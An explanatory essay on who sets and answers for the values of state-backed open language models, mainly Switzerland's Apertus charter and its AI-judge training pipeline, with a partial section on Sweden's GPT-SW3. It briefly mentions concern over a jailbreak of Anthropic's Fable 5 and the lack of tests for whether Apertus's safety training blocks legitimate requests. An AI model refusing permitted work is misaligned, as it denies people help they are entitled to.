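# Who governs the values of national and sovereign open language models

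## What a national language model is and where its values come from

A language model is a program that estimates which words should follow a given text; assistants such as ChatGPT run on one. A national language model is one that a state, a public institution or a publicly funded consortium builds or commissions. Politicians more often call it a "sovereign model". *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, includes among its examples Singapore's SEA-LION, Switzerland's Apertus, the United Arab Emirates' Falcon models and Malaysia's ILMU. Lu, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their own work on SEA-LION and Apertus shaped the guide, so they have some stake in building.

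In that guide, "government" includes ministries, state-backed research bodies, and private firms over which a state has enough leverage to put national objectives first. A citizen who dislikes a model's answer would have to complain to a different office in each case, and in some cases there may be no such office.

Many national models are open-weight, which means anyone can download their weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A fully open model also comes with its training code and either its training data or the means to rebuild that data. Outsiders who have only the weights can ask a model thousands of questions and study its answers, but they need the training data and code to find out why it gives those answers.

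### Hardware, data and behaviour

People use "sovereign" to mean three separate things. A state controls hardware when the chips and data centres that run a model are on its territory or under its management. It controls data when its law governs the records that go into the system. It controls behaviour when someone in the country decides what the model says about disputed matters, what it refuses, and whose customs it treats as normal. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) cites a related distinction from Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute, which separates jurisdiction over personal and government data from the location of the servers and access to them.

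A state can control an AI system's data or hardware without controlling how the model behaves. Lu and colleagues describe how SkillsFuture Singapore, a public training agency, analyses 30,000 customer cases a quarter with a purchased model and a private database. The agency keeps its data private, but the vendor has already determined most of the model's behaviour. In November 2025 France and Germany announced a partnership with the French developer Mistral AI and the German software company SAP, which keeps the whole system in European data centres under a board of European nationals. This settles control of the hardware and much of the data, but not who decides what the system tells a citizen about a contested law.

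Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, tried to put all of this into one index. (Both work at the consultancy Accenture and write in a personal capacity.) They define a country's AI sovereignty as a weighted sum:

$$S = w_D D + w_C C + w_M M + w_N N$$

$D$, $C$, $M$ and $N$ are scores from 0 to 1 for data, computing infrastructure, control over models, and "normative alignment", which Singh and Sengupta use to mean embedding local languages, values and cultural priorities. The weights add up to 1 and reflect how much the planner cares about each. So a government that gives norms a weight of 0.1 can score 0.9 overall with a model whose values are entirely foreign.

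Oddly, the formula also makes normative alignment depend only on the money a government spends on it, whereas control over models rises when data and computing capacity rise together. This implies that a government could buy local values for a model it has no power to alter. $N$ also doesn't account for who chose the values. Singh and Sengupta do raise this issue in their prose, asking whose values and ethics go into such systems and "with what degree of democratic legitimacy". They point out that in India the central government owns the infrastructure, while cultural acceptability is often a matter for state governments and regional institutions. There may therefore be no single authority even over "national values".

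### Why governments want one

One reason to build a national model is language. American developers trained GPT-3 and Llama 3 on text that was roughly 92–95% English, according to *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025). Global models serve Burmese, Lao, Khmer or Tamil speakers poorly, and Lu and colleagues say SEA-LION was built to address that gap. Governments also hope for a model that knows local law and custom, but a domestic developer doesn't guarantee this. In tests of models from six countries, *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* found that some models scored well below foreign ones on questions about their own countries.

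Another objection to the cultural argument comes from *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), which observes that Meta, Google and NVIDIA use much the same language of preservation and inclusion for their own multilingual products. It argues that this language can deflect criticism of the extractive use of data annotators, the people who label and write training examples. The charge is against private firms, but it would also apply to a ministry that pays annotators poorly.

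Price is also a factor. As *Project Greenhouse* (2026) notes about organisations in general, those that depend on an outside provider have little say over what it charges. There is also the fear of losing access altogether, a risk that was mostly hypothetical until this summer.

On 12 June 2026 the American company Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. To ensure compliance, the company switched both models off for every customer, including Americans, but kept its other models available. An Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, *Anthropic Said Friday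 it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

It is less clear why the government issued the order. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details, but that it understood the government to be worried about a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, the company objected that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. On 26 June the government let some "trusted" US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it withdrew the controls, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards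 and releases for these and future models.

The shutdown lasted less than three weeks, but the European Commission's spokesperson said it further illustrated why Europe needs more technological sovereignty. Researchers drew opposite lessons from it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not build a competitor to Mythos or Fable 5 and should instead secure access through contracts, data-centre investments and credible trade threats.

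The episode is a good argument for having a model that nobody abroad can switch off, but a much weaker one for a model with national values. A ministry running any capable open-weight model, American or Chinese, on its own servers would have kept working through June. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned that nobody should count on companies to keep releasing such models, which strengthens the case for building one. The episode also doesn't explain why the existing projects began, since Switzerland, Sweden, Singapore, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, Taiwan and South Korea had all started theirs before it happened.

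### Five places where values enter

These countries disagree, for example, about whether two men should be able to marry. Same-sex marriage is legal in Switzerland, Sweden and Taiwan but not in Singapore, South Korea or the United Arab Emirates, and the EU's member states differ among themselves. A model asked whether it should be legal can answer yes, answer no, lay out the arguments or decline, and each of these is a value choice. Laying out the arguments treats the matter as open, which many Swedes would find strange and many Emiratis would find offensive.

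In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict each next word in a very large body of text. Nobody marks opinions as right or wrong at this stage, but if most of the text about marriage assumes that a couple is a man and a woman, the model will tend to continue new text in the same way. Developers influence this when they choose which languages and websites to include, and again when they filter the text. For example, if an engineer discards every page that contains a word from a list of sexual terms, the filter removes pornography but also many pages by and about gay people, which changes what the model learns about marriage even if the engineer had no view on the subject.

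Lu and colleagues write that building a model from scratch lets a government control every aspect of training, including the values embedded in the model. The government does have the formal power to decide, but it is doubtful that it exercises this much control in practice, because no ministry can read an entire training corpus and most of the choices look like data cleaning to the people who make them.

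Pretraining is expensive, so many developers start with a model that someone else has pretrained, called the base model, and train it further on national text and examples. Lu and colleagues describe this as far more cost-efficient than training from scratch, and say that the government keeps full control over the adapted weights. But that control doesn't reveal everything the base model has already learned, because most "open-source" models are really open-weight ones, whose original developers have not fully disclosed the data or the training. If the original developer trained the model to give a particular answer about marriage, that answer may remain unless the new developer tests for it and trains against it. Developers may also change base models over time, as Singapore has done with SEA-LION.

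**Post-training.** A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions and to prefer some answers to others. Developers commonly begin with example answers. A person, or often another model, writes a good reply to a question such as "Should two men be able to marry?", and the model is trained to imitate it. At this stage the value choice is easy to see because it is written out in the example answer.

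Developers then usually train on preferences. In the classic method, human raters see two answers, A and B, and pick the better one. A reward model learns to give each answer a score $r$ that fits their choices:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ end up about 0.85 apart. Further training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting too far from where it started. In the textbook version, this multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a common setting, two answers that began equally likely end up at odds of about 4,800 to 1. Real training stops well short of that optimum, but it can still turn a 70–30 split among raters into near-unanimity in the model. On a question that divides a country,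 the method's tendency to erase the minority view matters as much as who the raters were.

A judge model is a general language model that replaces the raters. The developer prompts it to score answers against a list of written principles, called a charter. Apertus has a charter, which its researchers wrote. A charter is far easier to read and debate than a million ratings, but how the judge model interprets it depends partly on that model's own training. Under the principle "Respect local traditions", either answer on marriage could score higher, depending on which judge model the developer picked.

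**The system prompt** is text that the operator of a service places before the user's first message. It does not change the model's parameters, so nobody can learn its contents by examining the weights. A ministry might use it to tell the model to state the current law on family matters and give no opinion. The instruction takes effect immediately, and the ministry can rewrite it at any time. But whoever runs a copy of an open-weight model writes their own prompt, so a government chatbot and a copy on a student's laptop can give different answers even though their weights are identical.

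A licence governs what people may do with the model but doesn't change the model's answers. Many licences contain or refer to an acceptable-use policy, which lists prohibited uses. A ban on discriminatory uses might cause problems for a group campaigning against same-sex marriage, while a ban on content that breaks local law might do the same for a group campaigning for it in a country that restricts such speech. The licence also determines whether either group may retrain the model and publish a version that answers differently. Enforcement is difficult because the developer cannot see what people do with the model on their own computers.

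None of these decisions is final. Singh and Sengupta warn that updates and training on user feedback can gradually shift a model's behaviour away from what its makers first intended. Anyone studying who governs a model's values therefore has to examine each release.

### What accountability requires

Knowing who made a choice is different from being able to hold them to account for it. Much later writing on AI has adopted the definition of accountability in Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens wanted to find out whether the European Union had the accountability deficits people said it had, and he thought the word had become too vague to help. He narrowed it to a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

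Under Bovens's definition of accountability, the actor has to explain itself to a particular forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office, so a press release to the world at large does not count. The actor has to feel obliged to give the explanation, although the obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. Consequences have to be possible but need not follow. Bovens avoided the word "sanction" because it would have excluded ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get wrongs put right. He also counted bad publicity as a consequence, which makes the definition rather broad (a hostile interview might satisfy it). For any given model, it is therefore worth recording what the consequence would be as well as whether there is one.

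Bovens treats transparency as a very important precondition for accountability, but it does not meet the definition by itself. A laboratory could publish every example answer about marriage that it trained on, and nobody would be holding it to account if no particular body had the job of examining them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies the same point to machine learning. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications that use language models, holds that accountability exists only if its actor, forum, standards, process and implications are all present. This matters for fully open models, whose makers sometimes offer openness as the answer to who is in charge.

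Consultation also fails to hold developers accountable, in this case because it comes too early. A survey before training informs the developer's decisions, but accountability requires the developer to justify afterwards how it used citizens' views. A developer could survey ten thousand people about marriage, ignore all their answers, and never have to explain why.

Bovens also distinguishes accountability from control. Orders, laws and financial incentives direct conduct, but they do not in themselves require anyone to explain that conduct. A ministry that writes the terms of a grant has control over a model project, but whether anyone has to account for the model's answers depends on what happens after the grant is paid.

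Public bodies usually answer to several forums at once. Bovens lists political forums (ministers, parliaments, voters), courts, administrative forums (such as auditors), professional peers, and interest groups and the wider public. These forums apply different standards, so peer reviewers might praise a training method that a parliamentary committee would find outrageous. Bovens doubted that answering to public panels and interest groups amounted to full accountability, since they often lack any power to judge or sanction.

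Bovens also described the problem of many hands, which is that so many people contribute to what an organisation does that outsiders cannot tell whom to blame. More people contribute to a national model than to most policies, including a foreign company that built the base model, contract annotators, and engineers who may have left before the release. *Follow the Norm* (2026) lists many hands among the barriers to accountability for AI, along with the habit of treating the system itself as a moral agent, which lets everyone involved avoid responsibility. One remedy Bovens discusses is to hold the organisation responsible as a body and let it assign individual blame internally. This is probably the workable option for a publicly funded institute.

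Five questions turn all this into something one can check for a particular model.

1. Who pays, and who appoints the people in charge? Whoever does so has a lever, and may be a forum too if it also demands explanations.
2. Who writes the value choices? This identifies the actor. The answer can differ across the five entry points, with engineers writing the filters and a ministry the system prompt.
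3. Who approves them? Approval beforehand is control. Often nobody outside the team approves anything, and that is itself an answer.
4. Who can inspect them? Anyone can test an open-weight model, but only a fully open one lets outsiders trace an answer back to its training data.
5. Who can force a change? A parliament that can cut the budget can, and so perhaps can a court. A user who downloads the model and retrains it gets a different model for themselves, while the official one goes on giving the same answer to everyone else.

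## Switzerland's Apertus and the charter its researchers wrote

Apertus, named after the Latin for "open", is a pair of language models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, that Swiss public universities released in September 2025. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe how they built the models. They published the weights, the training code, scripts that rebuild the training data, and the prompts they gave to other AI models that helped with the training. They also published the Swiss AI Charter, their list of principles for the models' answers. An outsider can therefore trace a value choice from the sentence that states it to the formula that trains the model on it.

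### Who pays and who directs

ETH Zurich, EPFL in Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano run the project as the Swiss AI Initiative. The researchers Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich and Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL lead it, according to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*. The front page of the project's website, *Open weights, open data, open science*, lists Swisscom, a telecoms company majority-owned by the Swiss state, as a strategic partner.

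ETH Zurich and EPFL are federal institutes, and CSCS is a unit of ETH Zurich. The federal government provides most of the institutes' money and appoints the ETH Board, which oversees them. But federal law also guarantees their freedom of research, and the government has no visible part in deciding what Apertus says. The technical report lists ten affiliations for its contributors and advisers, of which nine are universities, research institutes or the supercomputing centre, and the tenth is the law firm Vischer. Because the government funds the institutes, it could in principle demand that they justify the charter, but the project's documents describe no procedure for this.

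Control over computing time is a more immediate form of influence. Whoever allocates time on CSCS's Alps supercomputer could stop the next version of Apertus, although that would be a very blunt way to object to a clause about neutrality. In *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, a talk from May 2026, Schlag said that training the larger model took 4,096 graphics processors for three months. That is more than a third of the roughly 11,000 in Alps. In Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, the project's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, acknowledges some debate over how much public computing Apertus gets.

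The report's statement of contributions lists contributors by name for pretraining, data, post-training, evaluation and infrastructure, but it has no entry for the charter, so it is harder to find out who wrote it. This is a small-scale example of the problem of many hands, and the sensible response is probably to treat the organisation as the author, an approach Bovens discusses.

### The eleven articles

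Version 1.0 of the charter, dated August 2025, has 11 articles and 68 clauses in a little over two pages. Most of it would suit a chatbot from any country. Under clause 1.1, responses should be "helpful, harmless, and honest", a phrase familiar from Anthropic, whose "Constitutional AI" method the Apertus team adapted. Under other articles, the model should not pose as a doctor or lawyer, should make clear that it is an AI, and should leave final decisions to people.

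Articles 3 and 7 contain the recognisably Swiss material. Clause 3.7 begins, "To stay neutral, the system should avoid taking sides too soon". Clause 7.1 puts consensus ahead of winner-take-all outcomes. Under clause 7.5, the model should prefer "local and decentralized solutions" and apply subsidiarity, the principle that the lowest level of authority able to handle a matter should do so. Clause 7.6 favours "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts".

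These clauses describe how the Swiss like to govern themselves, but they are also political positions. If someone asks Apertus whether Switzerland should replace its many health insurers with a single national one, a model that follows clause 7.5 will lean against the idea because it would centralise health insurance. Clause 7.6 favours existing arrangements. A chatbot trained on that clause in 1960 might well have advised waiting to give Swiss women the vote in federal elections, which they won only in 1971.

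The charter also leaves unclear how Apertus should answer when asked whether two men should be able to marry. Clause 3.8 calls for a clear distinction between defending fundamental rights and taking contested partisan positions. Same-sex couples have been able to marry in Switzerland since 2022. Under the clause, Apertus should defend their marriage if it is a fundamental right but stay out of the debate if it is a partisan controversy. The charter has no list of rights that would settle this, so the answer depends on who or what applies the text, which in training was a language model from China.

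### From the text to the weights

The charter played no part in pretraining. The team had also collected Swiss web pages, court decisions, parliamentary proceedings and texts in Romansh, the country's fourth national language, but left them out to keep pretraining "as neutral as possible". The court decisions alone came to 9.1 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Anything Apertus learned about Switzerland at this stage therefore came from general collections in which about 60% of the text is English.

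That is an odd sort of neutrality, because the general web is slanted towards the people who write most of it. Leaving out Swiss texts may also have reduced the model's local knowledge. The team built a multiple-choice test, SwitzerlandQA, on subjects such as Swiss history, politics and insurance. The pretrained 70-billion-parameter Apertus scored 60.2%, while Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 72.7%. The Qwen model also led on a standard test of general knowledge, by 83.3% to 65.2%, so the missing Swiss texts can explain at most part of the gap.

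The team next trained Apertus on example answers. Those in the report's table total 4,184,087 (the text gives about 3.8 million), and 226 of them, or roughly one in 18,500, concern the charter. About 200 times as many are in Romansh. Most of the charter's influence on the weights must therefore come from the next stage, when the team trained Apertus to prefer some answers to others.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues reasoned that people mostly agree on what makes a good answer to a mathematical or factual question, so an existing reward model could score those answers. They wanted the charter to govern only questions where the answer depends on someone's values. To separate the two kinds, they had Qwen3-32B, another Alibaba model, rate questions from 0 to 3. In the prompt's examples, a multiplication gets 0, the causes of inflation get 1, and whether parents may withdraw their children from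 parts of the curriculum gets 3. The team then added questions from two other datasets, one of toxic prompts and one of conversations about values and controversies, and ended up with 380,537 ordinary prompts and 72,698 controversial ones.

Volunteers at ETH Zurich and EPFL supplied 800 labels to check the sorting, and Qwen3-32B's sorting matched their labels 73% of the time. The category is vague enough that any two volunteers agreed only 66% of the time, so no sorter could have done very well. Still, if the error rate held for the whole collection, more than 100,000 prompts went into the wrong group.

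If a controversial question is classified as ordinary, its answers are scored by Skywork-Reward-V2 instead of the charter's judge. Skywork-Reward-V2 is a reward model built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and trained on 26 million preference pairs. The political content of Apertus therefore depends partly on what is classified as political, and staff at two technical universities supplied the labels for checking that classification. The controversial group also mixes contested questions with merely harmful ones. For example, the report lists a request to flood online forums with misleading claims about vaccines as a sensitive prompt.

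Two Llama models and three Qwen models wrote candidate answers to the questions. For the controversial ones, they wrote in character, using personas drawn from a bank of 200,000, plus one that the team based on the charter. Apertus, at that point trained only on example answers, added ten answers of its own. The range of opinion in the training data therefore came largely from American and Chinese models writing in character. If none of them wrote the answer that a Swiss reader would have thought best, the judge couldn't pick it.

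**Scoring them.** For controversial questions, Qwen3-32B served as the judge model. Its prompt contained the whole charter, the question and one answer, followed by an instruction to rate the answer from 1 to 9 and reply with only the number. Before it replies, a language model assigns a probability to each possible reply, and the team used those probabilities to compute an average. If the judge gives an answer about marriage a probability of 0.2 for a 6, 0.5 for a 7 and 0.3 for an 8, the score is

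$$0.2 \times 6 + 0.5 \times 7 + 0.3 \times 8 = 7.1$$

The judge then compared the five highest-scoring answers in pairs. The team had found pairwise comparison slightly more accurate, but limited it to the top five to save computing time.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues numbered the charter's clauses so that the judge could base its ratings on particular ones. But their prompt also told the judge not to think or explain, so there is no record of which of the 68 clauses raised or lowered a score. The scores don't show, for example, whether an answer about marriage lost points for partisanship or for poor sourcing. Someone could run the judge again and prompt it for an explanation, but the explanation might not reflect what produced the original score.

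**Learning from the ranks.** The training algorithm, Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), looks at how an answer's score ranks against the ten reference answers that Apertus itself wrote to the same question:

$$R_q = \frac{\text{number of reference answers that score no higher}}{10}$$

If the score of 7.1 is at least as high as the scores of eight references, $R_q$ is 0.8. QRPO then adjusts the model so that the probability of each training answer moves towards a target. Setting the algorithm's error to zero gives that target as

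$$\frac{\text{new probability}}{\text{old probability}} = \frac{e^{R_q/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

where $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting point. The team scaled $\beta$ to the length of each answer, which made it about 0.03 on average. At that value the formula has a consequence that is easy to miss. An answer that matches or beats all ten references should become about 33 times more likely. One that matches or beats nine should stay roughly where it was. The answer in the example, with its respectable 0.8, should become about 24 times *less* likely.

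Real training moves the model toward these targets but stops well short of them, as it does with the textbook method. Apertus learns to imitate the answers the judge rates highest and to avoid those that are merely good. This is close to a winner-take-all method, which seems somewhat at odds with clause 7.1, although the winning answer may be one that sets out several views fairly. It also makes the judge's finest distinctions the most important ones, since much depends on which of several decent answers about marriage it happens to rate highest.

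**The system prompt**, which comes last, contains a summary of the charter. The team recommends it for anyone who runs Apertus as a chatbot, but operators are free to ignore it. The summary includes subsidiarity and gradual change. The prompt omits clause 3.7's warning against taking sides too soon, although it does include an instruction to present information neutrally. Another instruction is to write German the Swiss way, without the letter ß.

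### A Chinese judge of Swiss values

Qwen3-32B sorted the questions, wrote some of the answers and scored the politically important ones. The team also used it to derive safety tests from the charter's article on preventing harm. They advise readers to treat that output as a debug log, and note that it contains no tests for whether safety training interferes with legitimate requests. Alibaba, which developed Qwen3-32B, has some say in the values of Apertus by the standard Schlag set in his talk. He warned against leaving AI to foreign providers, arguing that "whoever trains the model decides its values and refusals".

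There are decent reasons for using Qwen anyway. It was a strong model that anyone could download, and nobody in China can alter or switch off a copy that runs in Lugano. The principles in its prompt were the charter's, not Alibaba's. Because the judge's weights and the prompt are both public, a sceptic can repeat the scoring and look for problems. But the sceptic can't trace a suspicious score back to its cause, because Alibaba has not released Qwen's training data. Apertus is fully open, but one step in its value training therefore relies on a model that is only open-weight.

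It is hard to say how much this affects the answers. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the judge by having Qwen3-32B make a good answer worse step by step, adding false facts, contradictions or typing errors. They then checked whether the judge's scores fell accordingly. The prompt asked for lower quality and told the model not to change the narrative content. The test can therefore show that the judge gives bad answers lower scores, but not that it can tell a neutral answer from a partisan one, as clause 3.7 required. Taiwan's political status would make a good test case, since a Chinese developer has obvious reasons to train a model towards one answer.

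An American judge would have had its own problems. In the sorting task, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did almost as well as Qwen3-32B (72.0% against 73.4%, a difference that could easily be chance with so few labels), so the team could plausibly have used both as judges too. If judges from different countries disagreed about an answer, the researchers would have had reason to suspect a biased judge or an unclear charter. The 2025 report names only Qwen3-32B as the charter's judge, but by May 2026 Schlag was describing the judges as "a diversity of strong open-weight AI models", so the team may have started using several.

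The other option was to ask people. According to Schlag's slides, the team trains the behaviour of Apertus without direct human feedback. QRPO would have allowed such feedback, since the algorithm works from rankings and, as Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out, those can come from humans. Swiss raters could have ranked the answers to a few hundred questions, though they could never have read all the answers to all 72,698, which had more than ten each. The team could then have compared the raters' choices with Qwen's. This would have tested Qwen on the judging it was used for, probably at modest cost.

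### The survey of residents

The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the text of the charter, recruiting them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and through a laboratory at ETH Zurich. Each respondent read all eleven articles in random order and rated how far AI chatbots should follow each one, on a five-point scale from "always/definitely yes" to "always/definitely not".

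The team reports that agreement with the charter's articles averaged 97.3%, leaving out neutral and unsure answers. Agreement was lowest for the article on licensed professions, at 92.6%. For the article on preventing harm, 91.3% of respondents thought chatbots should *always* follow it. Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that the results give them confidence that the charter captures shared Swiss values.

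The survey's figures are slightly inconsistent. The team computed its statistics from the roughly 88% of respondents who passed an attention check, and 88% of 163 is about 143 people. One person in 143 is 0.7%, but the smallest nonzero share in the table is 0.5%, which implies about 185 respondents. The row for Article 3 fits 185 exactly, with 1, 6, 9, 39 and 130 people giving the five possible answers. Since 163 is 88% of 185, the most likely explanation is that 185 people took the survey, 163 passed the check, and the table counts all 185.

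The headline average is also slightly off, because the eleven agreement rates in the table average 96.4%. If neutral answers are included in the total, about 91% of responses were favourable. None of this changes the overall picture, but a reviewer should catch it. Hernández-Cano and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of the report in July 2026, at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Its abstract covers data and languages but doesn't mention the charter or the survey.

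The bigger problem is that the approval is hard to interpret. Respondents judged each principle separately, in a finished text with no alternative to compare it with. Hardly anyone will say that a chatbot should be inaccurate or disrespectful. The team could have tested support for clause 7.6 by asking whether people preferred it to a clause that told the model to support rapid change when the evidence favours it. Instead, respondents gave a single rating to all eight clauses of Article 7, so someone who liked consensus but disliked gradualism could not say so.

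The team also did not report a comparison with another country. It seems quite likely that Germans or Brazilians would approve of the charter at the same rate, since little of the text is specifically Swiss. If so, the survey measured what people in general want from a chatbot.

In a separate task, the Swiss residents surveyed ranked the eleven principles by importance. They put verified facts and sound reasoning first by a wide margin, and also rated human agency and preventing harm highly. Article 7, on collective decision-making, is the most Swiss part of the charter and covers consensus, subsidiarity and gradual change. It ranked among the less important principles, along with long-term thinking and the handling of value conflicts, though 87.5% of respondents still wanted chatbots to follow it usually or always. The ranking had no evident effect on training, because the judge received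 all eleven articles with no indication that some mattered more.

### The charter since 2025

In the 2025 report, the team announced plans to open the charter to other institutions, communities and stakeholders through a "democratized process". The team also promised "participatory refinement" in the charter's preamble. In a May 2026 talk, Schlag described the charter on a slide as "our current view on how AI models ought to behave". On another slide, he complained that a few people decide behind closed doors how AI models behave. Apertus has made its charter public, but only a few people have written it so far.

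Version 1.5 of Apertus came out on 24 July 2026. Public AI, which hosts Apertus for users abroad, now calls the charter the "Apertus Charter (formerly known as the Swiss AI Charter)" in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), and says the new models adhere to it more strongly. It gives no reason for the new name. The name suits a model with users all over the world, and the eleven articles of the charter's version 1.0 never mention Switzerland, though the preamble does. But dropping "Swiss" weakens the implication that the Swiss public has some claim on the text, and naming the charter after the product makes it look more like the developers' own.

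*Apertus-v1.5-8B*, Swiss AI's download page for the smaller model, refers users to the Apertus Charter for the principles that govern the model's responses. It also says a technical report will follow "in the coming weeks". In mid-October, the newest items on the Swiss AI Initiative's front page were the 1.5 release, a summit for builders of open models and a guide to running Apertus. None announced the report, which would be the natural place to explain which models judged the answers for version 1.5 and how the team measured the stronger adherence.

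None of these documents mentions a public process for revising the charter, but this is only weak evidence that there hasn't been one, because release announcements are written to list features. Jaggi told EPFL that version 1.5 incorporates feedback from the first release, but the improvements he then described were capabilities such as understanding images. (The comparison of the cases covers EPFL's citizens' assembly.) There is still time for a public process before the next big training run. Schlag expected Apertus 2.0 by the end of 2026, while the roadmap that Swissinfo cites puts it in 2027.

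### What openness leaves undecided

Ning Wang, an ethicist and political scientist at the University of Zurich, has made the most direct criticism of this arrangement. In *Ethics cannot be an afterthought*, an interview with the Swiss academy of engineering sciences (SATW), she welcomes the release of the code and data because it lets journalists and civil society examine the assumptions built into the model. But she argues that transparency can expose political questions without settling them. Someone still has to decide which data counts as representative and which norms go into the filters and the alignment, and publishing the result doesn't give that person the authority to make those choices.

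Wang also objects to a weaker kind of inclusion, in which developers invite people to take part after setting the agenda. The 2025 survey fits that description fairly well. She prefers independent review boards, structured procedures for dissent and audits that include people outside the team. These could be forums in Bovens's sense if the team had to answer their questions and could face consequences for bad answers.

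The project's published documents suggest two replies, though neither mentions her by name. One is that complete transparency makes it possible to audit every step of development. This is true and useful. Anyone can find the inconsistencies in the survey table because the team published it, but nobody has to respond to the person who finds them.

The other reply is that Apertus is a foundation for others to adapt. Lavrovsky told Swissinfo that he knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred derivative versions, including one from Singapore's SEA-LION project. If a canton or a company dislikes the charter's gradualism, it can train the model differently. Users of closed models don't have this freedom, but it is useful mainly to organisations with engineers. A resident who uses somebody else's chatbot gets whatever values its operator has kept.

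Wang also sees adaptation as a risk, since the model's ethical commitments may erode each time someone retrains it. The licence does not prevent this, because it lets people modify the model without keeping the charter. The model also has an acceptable-use policy, but it may not bind every user. In *Apertus: Swiss Open Source LLM*, a thread on an open-source licensing forum, one participant argued that the policy does not bind anyone who receives a copy from a third party under the open-source licence. Another quoted a clause from the first version's policy that requires users to indemnify ETH Zurich and EPFL against claims arising from their use of the model. The user would thus tend to be held accountable for a harmful answer, even where the researchers who wrote the charter had shaped it.

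The project has a procedure for people who want their personal data or copyrighted text removed. They can write to Swiss AI, which promises to address data-protection requests by updating its filters and releasing new weights at least twice a year. People with other objections, such as to what Apertus says about marriage, can use the general contact address on the page that describes this procedure.

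## Sweden's GPT-SW3 and the choices made in data and release

AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, led the development of the GPT-SW3 models between 2021 and 2023. Its papers, model cards and licences do not state what values the models' answers should follow, so a Swede who dislikes an answer has no written values to object to. The models' values came from the choice of data instead. AI Sweden then spent most of a year deciding who could use the models.

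The GPT-SW3 models are now mainly of historical interest. *Lessons Learned from GPT-SW3* (Ekgren, Cuba Gyllensten et al., 2022) describes the first, which had 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 GB of Swedish text. Most people now use the name for the second generation, which has up to 40 billion parameters and also covers Norwegian, Danish, Icelandic and English.

### Who built it and who decided

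AI Sweden worked on GPT-SW3 with RISE, a state-owned research institute, and with the media and language branch of WASP, a research programme funded by the private Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation. Ekgren, Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues (2023) report in *GPT-SW3* that Vinnova, the government's innovation agency, supported the work under three contracts. WASP arranged time on Berzelius, a supercomputer at Linköping University, and the chip company Nvidia helped with software.

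Lindholmen Science Park, a company in Gothenburg that hosts AI Sweden and licenses the models, had the final legal say. In practice, the researchers seem to have made the choices that shaped the models' answers. In its datasheet, a standard description of the training data, AI Sweden names its own language-technology group as the core team behind the dataset and says that the weight of each source was "manually decided beforehand", taking into account its value, origin and language.

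None of these documents mentions a ministry, an outside board or Vinnova approving the data or the models' behaviour. Vinnova could have refused to fund the next stage, which gave it some control in Bovens's sense, but there is no sign that it asked anyone to justify the models' outputs.

### What the models read

No public collection of Nordic text was large enough, so the team assembled one. *The Nordic Pile* (Öhman, Verlinden and colleagues, 2023) reports that they gathered 1,500 GB and kept 1,209 GB after removing duplicates and poor-quality documents. English made up the largest share of the remaining text. The team then changed the proportions by repeating some texts during training and using only part of others.

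| Language | Share of the cleaned collection | Share in training |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 26.0% | 35.3% |
| English | 40.2% | 23.4% |
| Norwegian | 11.6% | 17.3% |
| Danish | 10.8% | 14.8% |
| Icelandic | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| Program code | 9.5% | 6.5% |

Swedish made up half of the Nordic text, close to Sweden's share of the four countries' combined population. The team doesn't give population as its reason, so the match may be a coincidence.

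The choice of Swedish sources probably mattered more. Two forums, Familjeliv and Flashback, supplied 63 GB, a fifth of all the Swedish text. Familjeliv covers parenting and family life, and Flashback is an anonymous forum known for tolerating opinions that other sites remove. The team trained the models on Swedish conversational text about twice but on ordinary Swedish web pages only once, which raised the conversational share of the Swedish text from 21% to 29%. If the team weighted sources within the conversational category equally, Flashback alone accounted for about 15% of the Swedish text that GPT-SW3 learned from.

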